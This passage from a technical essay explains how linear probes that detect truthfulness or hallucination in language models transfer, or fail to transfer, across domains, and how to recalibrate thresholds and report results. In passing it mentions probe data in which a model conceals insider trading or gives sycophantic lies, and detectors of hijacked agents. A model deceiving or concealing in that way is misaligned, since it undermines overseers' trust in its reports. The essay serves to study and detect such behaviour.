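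For example, suppose each domain has its own axis as before, but true and false statements also shift hidden states by 0.5 in opposite directions along an axis common to all domains. A difference-of-means probe trained on one domain then has an AUROC of 0.999 on that domain and 0.74 on the others, and the cosine between two such probes is only 0.2. But the sum of six probes has an AUROC of 0.86 on a seventh domain, and a probe that uses only the common axis would reach 0.92 on every domain.

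Azizian and colleagues also searched for the best weighted sum of the six other probes and found that it did worse than a probe trained on the target. This shows that the target has useful information outside those six directions. The same is true in the example with a common axis, so the result doesn't show that nothing is shared. A better test would be to add training tasks and see whether performance on the excluded task improves, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

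Joint training can also give one domain too much influence. Vicidomini found a truth direction for each of eight types of fact in Qwen2.5-1.5B, such as official languages and continents, and another for all eight together. The joint direction was nearly identical to the continent direction (cosine 0.99), and the continent direction pointed away from the directions for facts about languages. A joint probe can therefore score well on average while its predictions are reversed in some domains, so testers should report each domain separately.

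### What the angle between two probes shows

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including the definitional and empirical probes, which transferred almost perfectly. Instead, they used what they call the Mahalanobis cosine:

w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

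The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test cases. Probe A's score is w_A · h plus a constant, so w_A · Σw_A is the variance of its scores on the test data. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores.

Two probes' scores can be highly correlated even when the angle between their directions is large. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has one of 0.01, the second hardly affects either score, and the scores have a correlation of 0.998.

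Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of this close fit for future work, but much of it follows from the definitions. Probe B was trained on the test domain and separates true from false almost perfectly there, so its scores mostly reflect the gold labels. If another probe's scores correlate strongly with B's, they will also correlate strongly with the labels, which is nearly the same as that probe having a high AUROC.

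We can make this precise if half the cases are true and the scores for true and false cases follow bell curves of equal width. If r is the correlation between a probe's score and the gold label, then

AUROC = Φ(√2 × r / √(1 − r²))

| Correlation with the gold label | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The values lie almost on a straight line, as they do in Ying's data. The fit is therefore partly built in and isn't independent evidence about how the model represents truth. The measure also can't predict transfer to a domain without gold labels, because it requires a probe trained on that domain. A tester with enough labels to train that probe could calculate the AUROC directly.

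The measure still gives reason to be cautious about the ordinary cosine, which explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell after transfer in Azizian's experiments. The failed transfers are much better evidence for their position than the angles are.

### Erasure and steering

Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate general and specific directions by removing information from the hidden states. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were accurate across domains. The first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test where the model concealed insider trading.

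They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on each domain alone. Most of the remaining directions worked well in their own domain but performed near chance in others.

In another experiment, researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to detect truth in one domain. Probes trained on the other domains still worked perfectly on those domains, so those domains don't depend entirely on the erased directions. But the probes no longer transferred to some domains where they had worked before. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the truth information to directions shared by three to six domains, which suggests a mix of partly shared signals.

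This is good evidence that the truth signal isn't confined to a single direction. But we can't infer the number of constructs from the number of directions, because removing a probe's direction may not remove the whole signal. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to compare probes, false statements were at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and true ones at (2, 4) and (4, 4). Truth moves the average hidden state in only one direction, (3, 4), but logistic regression finds (1, 4). If we remove that direction, the perpendicular direction (4, −1) still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.875, so a single shift can produce two perpendicular probes that both work.

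A direction can also predict truth while having little effect on what the model writes. Ying and colleagues added directions to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, then measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average (0.05 in log terms), while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07 in log terms).

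Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction from joint training may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. But the test favours the specific directions, because many of them came from factual statements and the test questions were also factual. The sycophancy direction lowered the ratio even more than the general one did, so the sycophantic lies in the joint training may explain the general direction's poor result.

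### What a failed transfer can mean

Failed transfer has at least three possible explanations. The domains may share no property that a linear probe can find. They may share one that the training data did not isolate. Or the probe may depend on a confounding feature that behaves differently in the new domain.

A nuisance variable can produce almost the same transfer results as separate truth axes. Suppose truth lies at +1 or −1 along one axis in every domain, and formality of wording lies at +1 or −1 along a second. In the trivia data, all the true statements are formal and all the false ones informal, while in law the pattern is reversed. A probe trained on trivia gives truth and formality equal weight, so in law they cancel out and its AUROC is 0.5. When the training data include both domains equally, formality no longer helps, and the probe learns to use only the truth axis.

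| Trained on | Tested on | Separate truth axes | Shared truth axis and a reversed nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivia | trivia | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| trivia | law | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| trivia and law | either | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| trivia and law | medicine | 0.5 | 0.998 |

The top three rows, which show the failed transfer and the joint probe's success, are nearly identical in both cases. We therefore need the result on medicine, which was not in the training data, to tell the two cases apart.

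Real datasets often differ in ways that could produce this effect. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) warns that a probe can depend on a dataset's vocabulary or format. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), all the questions were medical. Switching to a different collection of questions reduced the probes' performance more than changing the medical specialty or the formality of the language, even when both collections came from exams.

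Transfer can also look better than it is when datasets share a cue other than truth. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about one subject and tested them on others, including geography and science. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, and the probes scored at least 0.965 at every layer. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have detected the template used for the lies, which was the same for every subject. The high scores in even the earliest layers make this more likely, because surface features are often detectable in earlier layers than truth is.

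Transfer sometimes fails because the truth signal in one domain is too weak to estimate its direction. Vicidomini found directions for 33 types of fact, then repeated the process with different samples. In OLMo 2 1B, the pattern of cosines between the directions had an average correlation of only 0.59 from one sample to another. Only 13 of the 33 types had an AUROC above 0.6, and the correlation rose to 0.91 when the comparison included only those types. Directions for facts the model doesn't know are mostly noise, so they will look unrelated to other directions even if the model represents known facts consistently.

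Testers can check for measurement error by training two probes on separate halves of the same domain's data and correlating their results. If r_A and r_B are these correlations for two domains, and the errors are independent, the expected correlation between the domains is at most √(r_A × r_B). With values of 0.6 and 0.8, the limit is 0.69 even if both domains have the same underlying signal.

Several checks together can therefore narrow down the cause of a failed transfer.

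| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| a new probe trained on the target domain also fails | the signal is too weak, or the layer or labels are wrong |
| the original probe works after its training data are balanced for a nuisance | the probe depended on that nuisance |
| performance on an excluded domain rises as training domains are added | a shared property that narrow training missed |
| it stays near chance with many varied training domains | no shared property that this kind of probe can find |

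The last result is the strongest evidence for different constructs, but its strength depends on how varied the training domains are. If five of six training sets contain trivia, failure on mathematics may only mean that the probe learned about trivia. When leaving out a domain, the tester should also leave out closely related datasets, such as a second set of legal questions from the same exam. The tester should also choose the layer, regularisation and threshold using only the training domains, because choosing them on the excluded domain would use labels that are supposed to be held out.

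## Using a probe whose scores do not carry over

A probe that fails an invariance test may still be useful in the new domain. The remedy depends on what changed in that domain and how many labelled statements the user can get from it.

| Finding in the new domain | What to do |
|---|---|
| the intercept differs | reset the threshold |
| the loading and the error differ in the same proportion | rescale the scores |
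| the loading is smaller but the error isn't | retrain the probe |
| true statements score no higher than false ones, or lower | don't use the probe there |
| nobody has tested the domain | abstain, or flag the case for a person to check |

### Resetting the threshold

A probe can rank cases well in a new domain even when its threshold fails there. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, scored written cases from 20 regulatory domains for compliance with a rule. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of compliant cases in one domain wrongly flagged a median of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs.

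Suppose, as before, that false trivia statements score N(0, 1) and true ones N(2, 1), and that the law intercept is 1.5 lower. A user who can tolerate the probe accepting 5% of false statements sets the trivia threshold at 1.645. The probe then accepts 64% of true trivia statements. With the same threshold in law, it accepts only 13% of true statements and fewer than 0.1% of false ones. Lowering the law threshold to 0.145 restores the acceptance rates of 64% for true statements and 5% for false ones.

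The user needs labelled legal statements to estimate the shift of 1.5. With 50 true and 50 false ones, the estimate will usually be within 0.2 of the right value, giving a false-positive rate between about 3% and 7%. This works only if the intercept is the only thing that has changed. If the error is also twice as large for legal statements, the new threshold accepts 21% of the false ones.

It is safer to measure the false-positive rate directly, but this takes more labels. To estimate a rate p to within d at 95% confidence, the number of labelled negatives (here, false statements) is

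n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.02, n is about 456 false statements per domain. If 40% of the statements in a domain are true, the user has to label about 760 to find that many false ones. If 80% are true, it takes about 2,280.

Writing false statements is easier than finding them, but a probe may not score them as it scores the model's own errors. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained a probe on right and wrong answers supplied by a dataset of common misconceptions. A probe of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but the difference-of-means direction scored 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself.

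Tuning the threshold to maximise F1 is also risky, because F1 depends on how common errors are. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned thresholds this way in several domains, including a scientific one where 93% of answers were hallucinations and a common-sense one where 2.5% were. Thresholds tuned on domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.06 in the common-sense domain, where flagging every answer would score 0.05.

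Thresholds sometimes carry over. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should give up on a mathematics problem. The probe was trained on GSM8K, but with its original threshold it did nearly as well on much harder olympiad problems as a probe trained on them. A fall in accuracy is a poor guide to which thresholds need recalibrating. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers and found that the accuracy gap between two domains only weakly predicted how much recalibration would help.

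### Rescaling, retraining or giving up

If false legal statements score N(0, 0.5) and true ones N(1, 0.5), doubling every legal score makes the distributions match those for trivia. When both the loading and the intercept differ, the user can apply Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input. The regression's weight corrects for the loading and its constant for the intercept, but the resulting probabilities become wrong if the share of true statements later changes. The fitted formula doesn't carry over between domains either. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiments, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.023 in the domain used to fit the formula and 0.156 in others. Half the cases in each domain were compliant, so unequal base rates can't explain the difference.

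Rescaling does not help if the loading falls to 0.5 while the error stays at 1, because rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe then accepts only 13% of true statements. The user has to retrain the probe, preferably choosing among candidates by their nuisance sensitivity as well as their AUROC. Vaddi and Vaddi likewise recommend collecting new labels and retraining for each domain.

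Flipping the sign of the score is an unreliable fix when the relation between score and truth is reversed. The reversal suggests that the probe depends on something other than truth, and the relation may reverse again within the same domain. Flipping the probe that detects whether the first number is bigger would fix its scores on "smaller than" sentences, but it would still be useless on a mixture of "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences.

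### Why centring the scores can mislead

Someone without labels may try to remove an intercept difference by subtracting each domain's average score. The average in domain j is

νⱼ + λpⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of true statements. Centring therefore removes the intercept, but it also removes a real difference in how many statements are true.

Suppose false statements average 0 and true ones 2 in both domains, so there is no intercept shift to correct. If 80% of statements are true in the first domain and 40% in the second, the domains' mean scores are 1.6 and 0.8. Centring subtracts these means, so true statements now average 0.4 in the first domain and 1.2 in the second, an error of 0.8 that the correction created. A raw threshold of 1 in the first domain becomes −0.6 after centring, which is equivalent to a raw threshold of 0.2 in the second. The probe then accepts 42% of false statements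 in the second domain instead of 16%.

Centring works if the base rates are equal. If the user knows the base rates, subtracting λpⱼ from each average leaves the intercept. An error of 0.1 in one base rate then changes the result by only 0.2.

Choosing a threshold that makes the probe flag the same share of cases in every domain has the same weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tried this with 200 unlabelled cases. It only partly reduced one detector's false alarms, and it made another detector miss most attacks. More elaborate methods align the hidden states. *TruthPrInt* (2025), which detects objects that a model wrongly reports seeing in an image, matches the main directions of variation in the new domain to those in the training domain. Those directions can also depend on the class balance, and *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution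 Shift* (2022) discusses earlier alignment methods that failed on images of digits when the balance differed between domains.

Comparing each answer's score with the scores of altered versions of the same answer avoids the problem of scores that do not carry over between domains. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that two scores worked well within most domains but had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.60 when the domains were pooled. The questions had numerical answers, so the paper created altered versions by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5 to each answer, then used their scores to normalise the original answer's score. This greatly improved detection across the pooled domains.

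A simplified version shows why this can work without labels. If the answer is right, all six alternatives are wrong, and its score minus their average is (ν + λ) − ν = λ. If the answer is wrong, the difference is 0 when all the alternatives are also wrong and −λ/6 when one of them is right. The intercept ν cancels in each case, and the calculation doesn't use the base rate. But suitable alternatives are harder to find for a legal holding than for a number.

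### Separate probes, a router or one joint probe

A user with several domains can train a separate probe for each, with or without a router that selects among them, or train one probe on all the domains together.

| Approach | Labels needed | In an unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| separate probes | truth labels in every domain | no suitable probe |
| router and separate probes | the same, plus the domain of each case | sends the case to a wrong probe unless it can abstain |
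| one joint probe | truth labels in many domains, and a threshold check in each domain of use | may rank cases well, but with an unknown error rate |
| weighted mix of existing probes | a few truth labels in the new domain | can't set the weights |

The router adds little labelling work, because people can label a statement as legal without checking whether it is true. Some routing errors can also do little harm. With thresholds of 1 for trivia and −0.5 for law, the probe accepts 84% of true statements in both domains. If the router sends a tenth of legal statements to the trivia threshold, the probe accepts 79% of true legal statements. Some systems learn the groups themselves. *FLaG* (2026), for example, assigns each answer partly to several specialised detectors and combines their results.

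A router trained only on trivia and law will still assign a medical statement to one of them. One simple safeguard is to measure how far each hidden state lies from the average for its assigned domain, and to abstain if it is farther away than 99% of that domain's statements. This also rejects 1% of statements from the familiar domains. The check can't detect a new domain whose hidden states are close enough to that average to pass but whose intercept differs.

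Of these approaches, only joint training offers much for an unseen domain, and its results vary widely. Training on a broader range of data appears to help. Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on ten sets of compliance and safety data and tested it on an eleventh, rotating through all eleven. The average AUROC was 0.556 with ten labelled pairs in total and 0.707 with ten pairs from each source, although the latter also used ten times as many labels. Using the full training data gave 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes trained on the target. A classifier given only the words also averaged 0.728.

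A few labels from the new domain can help more than many from another domain. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), using only 30 labelled target examples to choose which parts of the model to read generally worked better than using another dataset's full training set.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, combined detectors trained on five question-answering datasets with one trained on a few labelled questions from a sixth, the target, and learned how much weight to give each. To avoid overestimating the new detector's performance, they split the target questions into three parts and scored each part with a detector trained on the other two. With 25 labelled questions, the combined detector had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the new detector alone. With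 50 questions, the figures were 0.82 and 0.77. With all the training data, the advantage almost disappeared on TriviaQA.

Using 25 questions meant labelling 375 answers, since each question had three wordings and each wording had five answers. Even 375 answers are too few to check a false-positive rate. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 375 give as much information about an error rate as about 47 independent answers (375 / (1 + 14 × 0.5)).

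Lee and colleagues used more labels but had less success. They adapted probes to a new dataset with 500 labelled examples and reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the target dataset. The adapted probes therefore achieved 47% of the target-trained probes' improvement over chance. Their three datasets (common misconceptions, dialogue, and dialogue based on documents) differ more from one another than the question-answering datasets that Li and colleagues used, which may explain the weaker result.

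### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. To accept at most 5% of false statements, a user could score 99 labelled false statements and accept a new statement only if it outscores the fifth-highest of them. If a new false statement comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in the combined set, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and being accepted.

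For n labelled false statements and a target false-positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Ignoring ties, the average false-positive rate is between α − 1/(n + 1) and α. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the same bounds for the general method.

The guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves, and even a useless probe satisfies it, though such a probe accepts only 5% of true statements. The guaranteed rate is an average over possible sets of labelled statements, so with one particular set of 99, the actual share of false statements accepted could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of accepted statements that are false. If the probe accepts 64% of true statements and 5% of false ones in a domain where only 10% are true, 41% of the statements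 it accepts are false.

The argument depends on exchangeability: the new statement and the labelled ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. A change of domain breaks this. In the example, the threshold of 0.145 set on false legal statements would accept 44% of false trivia statements instead of 5%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found such failures in practice. It tested a method that removes doubtful claims from each answer and is meant to guarantee that a minimum share of answers have no false claims left. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from a small Qwen model, that share could fall below the guaranteed level, especially at strict settings.

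Azizian and colleagues tried conformal thresholds on tasks that their probes had not trained on, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| conformal for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version was much more reliable, but it rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. Azizian and colleagues attribute this to the probe, because a threshold can't make up for a direction that doesn't fit the new task.

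If the new material is a mixture of known domains, the user can weight the labelled cases to match it. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a case came from each domain, then used those probabilities as weights. When they applied this method to hallucination detection, the share of hallucinations it caught stayed much closer to the target as the mixture changed.

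Even when an error rate is guaranteed for a mixture of domains, the rates in individual domains can still differ widely. If false statements come equally from trivia and law, a threshold of 1.3 accepts 5% of them overall, but 10% of those from trivia and 0.3% of those from law. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each case. When the classifier is certain of the domain, this amounts to using that domain's own threshold.

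Other methods weight labelled cases by how similar their prompts are to the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) improved reliability across MMLU subjects this way. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a correction learned from the prompt, which keeps the overall guarantee and spreads errors more evenly across prompts. Both methods assume that similar prompts have similar scores, and neither can help much if no labelled data resembles the new domain.

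### What to report before claiming that a probe works across domains

1. The construct, and what the gold labels mean. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends stating whether labels mark factual correctness or agreement with a reference answer, and checking automatic labels against a small set that people have labelled by the same criterion.

2. The nuisances held constant, balanced or left to vary, including format, prompt, length, difficulty and base rate.

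3. The full transfer matrix, with the number of positive and negative cases and an interval for every cell. With 100 of each, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. The matrix also needs baselines, such as Garg's classifiers that see only the wording. Chance may not be 0.5 if the tester chose the best layer. When Sadhu and colleagues picked the best of 17 layers for a random direction, its average AUROC was 0.71.

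4. The shares of true and false statements accepted in each domain at one fixed threshold, chosen without labels from the test domains.

5. The result for each domain when training leaves it out, along with any closely related datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) kept the threshold at 0.5 for all 29 datasets it left out in turn, because tuning it on each would test the probe and the tuning together.

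6. The invariance or DIF results, giving the intercept and loading in each domain with intervals, the effect size, and the anchor. If the tester used gold labels instead of an anchor, the report should estimate how often those labels are wrong in each domain.
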